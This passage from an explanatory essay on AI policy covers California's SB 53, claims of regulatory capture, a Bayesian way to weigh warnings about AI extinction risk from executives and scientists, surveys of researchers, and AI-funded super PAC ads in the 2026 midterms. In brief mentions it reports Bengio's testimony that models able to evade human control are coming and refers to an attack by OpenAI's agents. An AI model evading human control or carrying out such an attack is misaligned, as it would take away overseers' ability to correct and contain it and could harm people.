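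Sacks's general worry that regulation is harder on small companies was reasonable. In a 2026 article in Reason, Nick Gillespie recalled Mark Zuckerberg's admission in 2018 that a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle. But SB 53 does little harm to start-ups. It covers only companies that have trained, or plan to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a start-up that can pay for that much computing can also pay to publish a page of basic facts. Start-ups that build products on someone else's model have no duties under the law.

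The law could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable, as the tobacco case showed, but the disadvantage to smaller companies here is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

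A more plausible version of the charge is that requiring what some companies already do costs them almost nothing, while competitors that have done less must spend money to catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the law required one, and the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already doing this voluntarily. This advantage may well have appealed to Anthropic. But the competitors that would have to spend more are large companies, not the start-ups Sacks was defending, and the public might be better off if they did catch up.

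Only the Attorney General can seek fines, so the companies have no say in whom the state prosecutes. SB 1047 would have added a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, with one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. Nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could have served on it. SB 53 created no such board, but it gives companies influence by letting each one write the framework that the Attorney General enforces against it, and a vague framework is hard to violate. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

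Neither bill shields companies from liability to people their models injure. SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid paying. SB 53 has no provisions that strict, but it doesn't restrict ordinary lawsuits. It does stop cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, which companies probably welcomed, and it keeps incident reports out of public records.

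Sacks's charge therefore describes SB 53 poorly. The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation is also doubtful, at least in California. In 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047 by dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred, and he made many of the changes it wanted. We can't tell from this what Anthropic's leaders privately hoped to gain.

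### Accusations of capture as a form of lobbying

Accusing others of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. If voters distrust big business, a company that wants no rules can tell them that big business is behind the rules. Some writers on AI policy call this "reverse regulatory capture". Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate accusations that seem to serve the accuser in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and cited Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Sacks also had a financial interest, since he kept some technology investments under White House ethics waivers while he advised the president.

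Sacks may still be right. Dismissing his charge of regulatory capture on the grounds that he profits from having no rules is the same kind of argument as dismissing support for rules on the grounds that the supporters profit from them. In both cases, the remedy is to look at the clauses.

Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

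Agenda-setting, which includes persuading officials that strict rules would mean losing a race with China, came up in fifteen of the interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in thirteen. Ten interviews covered the capture of academic research through funding and access to computers, and nine covered the control of information that only the companies have. Direct donations came up in only four.

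Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, but most did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Another expert believed that AI companies weren't yet seeking such barriers because their products weren't commercially successful, a reason that applies much less now. These counts reflect the beliefs of a small group of experts, so they can't show how much influence any channel had.

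SB 53's history fits their main worry. The Assembly committee listed the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized developers. The other changes helped the largest companies at least as much as medium-sized ones.

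This could be capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, because industry groups pressed for a weaker bill and got one. It was capture if the audits would have been worth their cost, and people who agree about the lobbying can disagree about that. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, applies the term more readily. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and finds that "regulation stifles innovation" is among the arguments people use most often to justify them. Regulation sometimes does stifle innovation, so although the opponents of SB 53's audits had a financial reason to use that argument, legislators still needed to find out whether it was true.

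### Bills that leave the details for later

The same questions are harder to answer about three measures OpenAI backed in 2026. Two are California bills, SB 813 on designating organisations to assess AI risks and AB 1405 on AI auditors. The third, Illinois's SB 315, requires the outside audits that legislators had dropped from California's SB 53.

Of the three bills, SB 813 most needs checking for a liability shield. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if a designated organisation had certified their model. A company might support that version mainly for the protection, so a legislator needs to know whether the clause is still in the bill before her. Even voluntary certification could also hurt smaller developers once customers start to insist on it.

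Large auditing firms can meet AB 1405's independence standards more easily than small ones, and the bill limits which auditors AI companies can hire. SB 315 makes developers pay for audits, and a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. The size of that difference depends on which companies have to comply and how thorough the audits are.

All three therefore depend on people who, after the vote, will choose the organisations, judge whether an auditor is independent and decide what counts as passing. An audit can be a serious investigation or a form that the developer fills in.

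SB 1047 could not be judged fully from its wording, because from 2027 a state agency would have set the threshold for computing power and written binding rules for auditors. The California Legislature limited the risk to start-ups by fixing the $100 million cost threshold in the bill, so the agency could not have extended the duties to newly trained models that cost less. But the agency could have raised the computing threshold far enough to exempt some large developers. In SB 53, legislators kept these decisions for themselves, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. SB 53 is therefore easier to judge from its wording but slower to change, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology.

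The companies' interests matter more once officials have such decisions to make. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise will seek advice from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected the industry to recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a central regulator would also face pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. Private assessors might avoid some of that pressure, but any that depend on AI companies for fees have a reason to be lenient.

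A legislator can deal with part of this by specifying in the bill who picks the assessor and who pays, but can't specify everything an assessor will have to decide about models that don't exist yet. Two people could read SB 813 equally carefully and still disagree about it because they expect different people to run the system it would create.

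## Warnings from company leaders, independent scientists and people who resigned

The text of SB 53 is public, but hardly anyone can check the claim that made legislators want it, that advanced AI might kill a great many people. The systems people fear most don't exist yet, and only a few companies can study the most similar existing ones. Legislators therefore have to rely on other people's accounts of the danger and decide how much to trust them.

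On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed it, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Dario Amodei and hundreds of academics also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible.

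The sentence contained no probability, date or policy, so company heads gave up very little by signing it. Since then, some employees have made real sacrifices to give similar warnings. Listeners shouldn't necessarily give the same weight to an executive, a professor and a former employee, even if they all use the same words.

### How much a warning should change a hearer's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 10 percent, for instance, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a warning, the rule is:

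*odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need strict rules. An engineer she knows to be sincere has an 80 percent chance of warning her if the danger is real and, because he sometimes makes mistakes, a 20 percent chance of warning her if it isn't. If he warns her, she should multiply the odds by 80 ÷ 20, or 4. This raises them from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent.

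Now suppose the warning comes instead from a company that would have issued it whatever its engineers found. The company was certain to warn her whether or not the danger was real, so she multiplies the odds by 1 and her estimate stays at 10 percent. The warning gives her no evidence about the danger, so she has no reason to go below 10 percent either.

Usually she won't know which kind of speaker she is hearing. If she thinks he is equally likely to be like the engineer or like the company, the chance of a warning is 0.9 if the danger is real (half of 0.8 plus half of 1) and 0.6 if it isn't. A warning should therefore multiply her odds that the danger is real by 1.5.

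| Chance that the speaker is sincere | Multiply the odds by | Her estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 | 31 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.9 | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 14 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.1 | 11 percent |
| 0 | 1 | 10 percent |

A small doubt about sincerity therefore matters a lot, but a completely sincere speaker can still be a poor guide. If an anxious man would warn her with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.8 when it isn't, his warning multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.1. That makes him hardly more useful to her than the company.

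Sincerity matters less once other people have confirmed the warning. Suppose the senator will vote for mandatory safety tests if she thinks the danger is more than 25 percent likely. If a company head is her only witness, her vote depends on his sincerity, because she ends up at 31 percent if he is sincere and 10 percent if he isn't. Now suppose she has already heard the same warning from two scientists who have no stake in the company, reached their views separately, and are each as reliable as the engineer. They bring her to 64 percent. A sincere company head would then raise her estimate to 88 percent, and an insincere one would leave it unchanged. His sincerity still affects her estimate about as much as before, but she votes for the tests either way. After a third such scientist, it would make a difference of only 9 points.

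She can multiply like this only if the scientists reached their views separately. If the second simply believed the first, his agreement adds nothing. Kauk (2026) gives an extreme example in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He put a question about human extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers, and warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Anyone who treated the answers as 241 independent opinions would mostly be counting the same few polls repeatedly.

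### Hinton, Bengio and the scientists who disagree

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the odds. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were on the horizon.

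Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds late in their careers. Hinton said when he left Google that he had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or further. Bengio had thought they were decades or centuries away. Both kept quiet about extinction for most of their working lives, when they thought it was remote, so they are probably responding to evidence in warning about it now. Neither had an obvious reason to want this conclusion, since it meant their life's work might turn out to be a disaster.

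Hinton and Bengio have some interests of their own. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and employed him for ten years. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI. One of its donors, Jaan Tallinn, had led Anthropic's first large investment round. But Bengio began warning about AI two years before he founded LawZero, and neither man stands to gain anything comparable to a founder's shares in Anthropic.

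Other experts are unconvinced, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. If LeCun is as reliable as the engineer, his denial divides the odds by 4, and the senator who had reached 64 percent should go back to 31 percent. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander mentions LeCun only in parentheses, noting that he runs a $3 billion AI company. That is relevant, but LeCun was already dismissing these fears when he worked at Meta, long before he started the company.

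Readers can examine some of the disagreement for themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could easily produce a virus capable of killing everyone. He compared it to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Readers can check Xing's argument with other biologists. Khlaaf's point affects how to treat the warnings as testimony, because witnesses usually report what they saw, while these warnings predict something that has never happened. Hinton, for example, may be an excellent judge of how neural networks learn and still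 have no track record at forecasting extinction.

### Two people who gave up money or risked it

Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. After the policy became public, OpenAI dropped it and told former staff it would not take back their vested shares. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused. He might have had other reasons, such as anger at the company, but someone who thought the danger was invented would probably have signed.

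Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

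Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. If money had been his motive, he could have waited two months and posted the same message. Researchers who had earlier left AI companies over safety, especially those who left Google, had usually waited until their shares vested. Coxon still has a financial interest, because he owns shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. It is hard to say which way those shares would bias him, since they might gain value if people took his warning as proof of how powerful OpenAI's models are, and lose value if governments acted on it.

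Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but not of how much he knows. He said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of competitors, but he was afraid that it would as the pressure grew.

Coxon had direct knowledge of what his colleagues believe. He wrote that executives phrase things moderately for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If this is true, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders think, whereas we would expect an advertising campaign to exaggerate it. Coxon had just accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he had little reason to flatter their leaders. Still, outsiders can't check his account of private conversations.

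Evan Hubinger, a colleague who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly confirmed part of it. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He called this a personal estimate and later said that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Hubinger hasn't given anything up, and a critic could say that he is promoting his employer's product. But he also wrote that researchers have no plan for controlling superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one, which a company would have little reason to advertise.

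### Alexander's case that the warnings are no plot

In October 2026 Alexander responded to people who think the warnings are a scheme to enrich the companies. In one version of the theory he describes, companies call AI dangerous to make it sound powerful. In another, they talk about extinction to distract people from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use. In the most popular version, they want regulation that would keep competitors out. Alexander considers all of these clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be very stupid.

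Alexander's evidence about the leaders is strong, at least for Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that it could destroy humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he was worried about whether AI organisations would cooperate on safety as more of them appeared. That year he hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. According to the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

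In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony makes it unlikely that he invented his fear for the share sale, and the record from 2013 almost rules it out. He may still have had business reasons for when he talked about it and how forcefully.

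Amodei's latest warning is also less informative because he was already worried in 2013, before anyone had built a modern language model. He might have gone on worrying whatever his company's researchers found, in which case his 2026 warning would be sincere but weak evidence of their results. The new information is in the details, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which other people have investigated. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, so their warnings are more informative in this respect.

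Market reactions give some support to the argument that the plot would be stupid. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that share prices around the world dipped after four AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. Frightening people can also backfire on a company. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger, who distrusts the AI companies, blames Altman's alarming predictions about jobs for much of the public hostility to data centres.

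But companies do stupid things, and a warning can be good for business without anyone having planned it. Investors who hear that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also hear that it may soon be powerful enough to replace a great many employees. When Amodei published his essay, many people expected Anthropic to raise about $100 billion in its first public share sale. He has talked about both a slowdown, which frightens investors, and extraordinary capabilities, which may attract them. Alexander's argument works well against the theory that the companies coordinated their warnings, but less well against the suspicion that Amodei was sincere and still emphasised whatever was convenient.

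### The AI Impacts survey

Alexander's claim about independent experts rests largely on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that this round covered 1,580 researchers, that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority.

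These figures match those in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report that describes the survey. The exact share was 51 percent, and 26 percent of the researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

The response rate was low. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. The 51 percent comes to about 760 people, roughly 4 percent of those invited. The true figure would be that low only if nobody who ignored the invitation was worried, which is very unlikely. But worried people may have been more likely to reply.

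Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this effect is small. She notes that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that the group pays people to take part. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else.

Her last point is good evidence that a few enthusiasts did not inflate the result. But answers from people who have barely thought about the subject may not be worth much. Grace concedes that there is little reason to consider such forecasts highly reliable. She thinks the survey is valuable because it disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

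The survey supports a weaker claim than the one Alexander makes. To show that independent researchers are "just as concerned" as company staff, he would need to compare the two groups, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the survey because those companies now publish less. The 2023 round gives his claim a little support, since respondents from industry and academia both gave medians of at least 5 percent. He also guesses that the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible after the incidents of 2026.

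The wording of a survey question also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the previous round objected to its framing and to its links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided mentioning extinction and asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Existential risk was named by 3 percent of the researchers, malicious use by 11 percent and misinformation by 9 percent.

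The two surveys are compatible. A driver might think there is a 10 percent chance that his brakes will fail this year and still say "traffic" when asked what worries him about driving, though that would be odd if he really believed the 10 percent. The low figure in the open question suggests that many researchers who write down 10 percent don't feel it as an urgent fear, but it isn't evidence of whether they should. O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate was no better than AI Impacts'. They report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited.

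Surveys of smaller or self-selected groups can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50 percent among people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before it began. An audience like that should become less worried after hearing what AI researchers think. "Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a loss of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

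### Shared circles and the choice of remedy

Alexander's evidence that Amodei is sincere also weakens his claim that the other experts are independent. Amodei was debating with Yudkowsky in 2013, and he later worked on a small safety team at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among the people who left to work on the dangers full-time. Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano is a respected researcher and his warning is serious, but he and Amodei have been reading and persuading each other for years. Olson adds that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and take money from funders who focus on existential risk.

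People who share teachers and friends may agree because the arguments are good. Astronomers learn from much the same textbooks, but their agreement about eclipses isn't suspicious because they can test their predictions. Believers in AI catastrophe mostly can't test theirs, so the best witnesses are people who came to the question from outside those circles, as Hinton and Bengio did. A senator who thinks that two scientists partly influenced each other should end up between the 31 percent that one scientist would justify and the 64 percent that two independent scientists would.

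Someone can accept the warning without accepting the proposed remedy. Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in his proposals for regulation, but that they would also be good for his business in the long run. Kinzinger takes the danger seriously but objects that a large company can easily afford to have outside safety assessors on its premises, while a start-up can't.

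Kinzinger is less convincing when he argues that rivals would not agree so quickly unless the deal was good for all of them. They would be about as likely to agree quickly if they all feared the same thing, so their agreement is weak evidence about their motives.

Researchers who take the risk of AI seriously can want to slow down, to spend more on safety at the current pace, or to get the benefits sooner. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of researchers said that faster AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace and 29 percent chose no change. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a similar division in an October 2026 poll. Nearly 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems, though the poll covered only 103 people.

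### How audiences treat a speaker's motives

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested how a speaker's interests affect persuasion. They gave students a newspaper interview about the powers of the courts, attributing the same opinions to either a respected public official or a habitual criminal. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly against him. When he argued for stricter courts, he was at least as persuasive as the official.

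The students' reaction to Joe was sensible, since a criminal has no selfish reason to want longer sentences. Coxon's audience probably reasoned the same way. People's responses to Amodei are harder to predict, because they disagree about whether talk of danger drives customers away or attracts them. The experiment also implies, uncomfortably, that a clever speaker can gain trust by seeming to argue against his own interests.

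People often suggest disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, after getting suggestions from advisers who had examined it more closely. When the advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

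Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because advisers felt free to exaggerate once the conflict had been disclosed, or because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who had never learned of the conflict. Guessing the value of a jar of coins is very different from judging testimony at a Senate hearing, where committees can call rival witnesses. But the result suggests that a senator who knows about Amodei's shareholding may still adjust too little for it.

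Listeners can also adjust too much. In *The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave scientific claims to 439 college students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. They followed each claim with criticism of the research behind it, an attack on the scientist, or both. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim about as much as criticising the evidence or alleging fraud did.

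Distrusting a scientist as much for a conflict of interest as for fraud is hard to justify, because a scientist who committed fraud has made up the evidence, while one with a conflict of interest may have good data. If voters react like Barnes and colleagues' participants, a critic of AI regulation could weaken the case for it as much by mentioning Anthropic's share sale as by finding a flaw in the evidence for the danger. A company that wanted to discredit Hendrycks or Coxon could use the same method.

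Many Americans seem to believe AI is dangerous but have little confidence in business. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of the 1,770 adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey the same year, about three in ten people trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, though that question covered all businesses, not just AI developers.

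The distrust remained when the companies called for caution in September 2026. Olson wrote that most people agreed the industry needed oversight, but that few trusted either the AI companies or the safety advocates who had come from them. He expected this distrust to delay oversight.

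## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

Donors who know that voters distrust the AI industry can still try to influence those voters with ads about other subjects. Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, an online ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. An ad in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI, but Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced both to money from Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation.

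### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may accept unlimited donations if it spends independently of candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that opposed California's SB 1047, launched it in August 2025. The firm and its two founders gave it $50 million, according to Federal Election Commission records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

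Koltai puts the total from these donors at $125 million. Some of that may have been pledges, because in April the group claimed to have raised $125 million when its filings showed only $50 million. The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans later backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. It sent $20 million each to Think Big, a committee that addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

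Its main opponent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million later. Public First Action funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both. FEC filings show that the nonprofit gave them $24.3 million in all.

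News reports often described these super PACs as funded by Anthropic, but Anthropic says neither of its donations can be used to influence an election. If that's true, the $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because when Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

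Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the first donation was legal for a government contractor. By then many newspapers had made the mistake, and Transformer argues that their error had helped Public First Action look like a match for its rival. Anthropic had not lied, but it had left a useful false impression uncorrected.

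Both networks have faced complaints about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* complains that Public First Action demands openness from AI companies while hiding its own donors, whereas Leading the Future names its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide how they spend their money.

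The networks disagree most clearly about state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework and backs candidates who oppose a patchwork of state rules. Public First Action wants to keep state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation, it denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is a fair point about audits and disclosure, but the policies also include export controls on AI chips. Anthropic would benefit from those controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors, though they may be good policy and Anthropic may want them for other reasons.

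### The attack on Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, the only candidate it had opposed by then.

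Bores once worked for Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) describes an ad whose narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Another Think Big ad, shown during a televised debate, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, according to Fortune (2026). None of the lines these reports quote concerned AI regulation.

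Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, gave a different reason for getting involved. He told CNBC in November 2025 that "crazy populists" were creating a patchwork of rules that would ruin a great technological opportunity. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, so he is unlikely to think that working there makes someone unfit for Congress. Bores accused the funders of hypocrisy, saying he had quit Palantir over its ICE contract while they had profited from it.

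The ad said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling technology for ICE. His campaign called this false and demanded that Think Big stop showing the ad, but the group refused, City & State (2026) reported. The civil rights group Arc of Justice, which has no known connection to the AI industry, also criticised his Palantir work, according to another report in City & State (2026).

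Bores lost on 23 June, with about 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 percent. The ads may not explain his loss, since groups favouring AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help him, over twice what Leading the Future spent. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. The attack brought him national attention, so it may even have helped him.

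The funders didn't get a winner who was friendly to the industry either. Lasher had promised to support a national halt to building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both big AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

### Advertisements from the other side

The groups supporting Bores were sometimes more open about the dispute. In one ad shown during the same debate, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's donors had designed to destroy Bores. The ad let viewers know that the race involved AI, though it focused more on the donors than on the RAISE Act. Another ad portrayed Bores as a champion of the working class.

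Elsewhere the pro-regulation network used much the same methods as its opponent. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that the network's ads seemed to support or oppose Trump depending on the audience, and the two Texas ads did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported in the spring that committees on both sides used generic names and avoided the subject of AI.

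| Ad | Who paid | Reason given to voters | Policy the network wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Bores, New York | Think Big | His work for Palantir | One national AI framework |
| For McAdams, Utah | Think Big | He opposed MAGA | One national AI framework |
| For Gober, Texas | American Mission | He is a "MAGA warrior" | One national AI framework |
| For De La Cruz, Texas | Defending Our Values | Party loyalties, with no mention of AI | Stronger AI safeguards |
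| For Allred, Texas | Jobs and Democracy | Party loyalties, with no mention of AI | Stronger AI safeguards |
| For Josh Gottheimer, New Jersey | Public First Action | He should "stand strong for AI safeguards" | Stronger AI safeguards |

The Gottheimer ad is the only one in the table whose stated reason matches what the network wanted. It asked viewers to call the congressman rather than vote for him, so, unlike the others, it may legally count as education about an issue. Anthropic's donations could therefore pay for an ad like this one but not for an ordinary campaign ad. The restriction pushes the company's money towards ads that discuss AI.

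Campaigners have a practical reason to leave AI out of their ads, since voters may care much more about immigration or drug prices than about who audits an AI model. That reason would apply even if they were proud of their position on AI, so the omission is weak evidence that the funders are hiding something shameful.

### The results in November

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won several primaries in the spring. The super PAC spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean in Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First Action's network spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who won her primary in North Carolina. Both networks then mostly stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

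Dozens of Leading the Future's candidates won in November, but most had been expected to. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group lost most of its competitive races, including a Senate seat in South Carolina on which American Mission had spent over $2 million. These results don't show whether AI money helped candidates or whether voters punished them for taking it, because the wins were mostly in safe seats and Democrats did well across the country.

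### What a speaker vouches for

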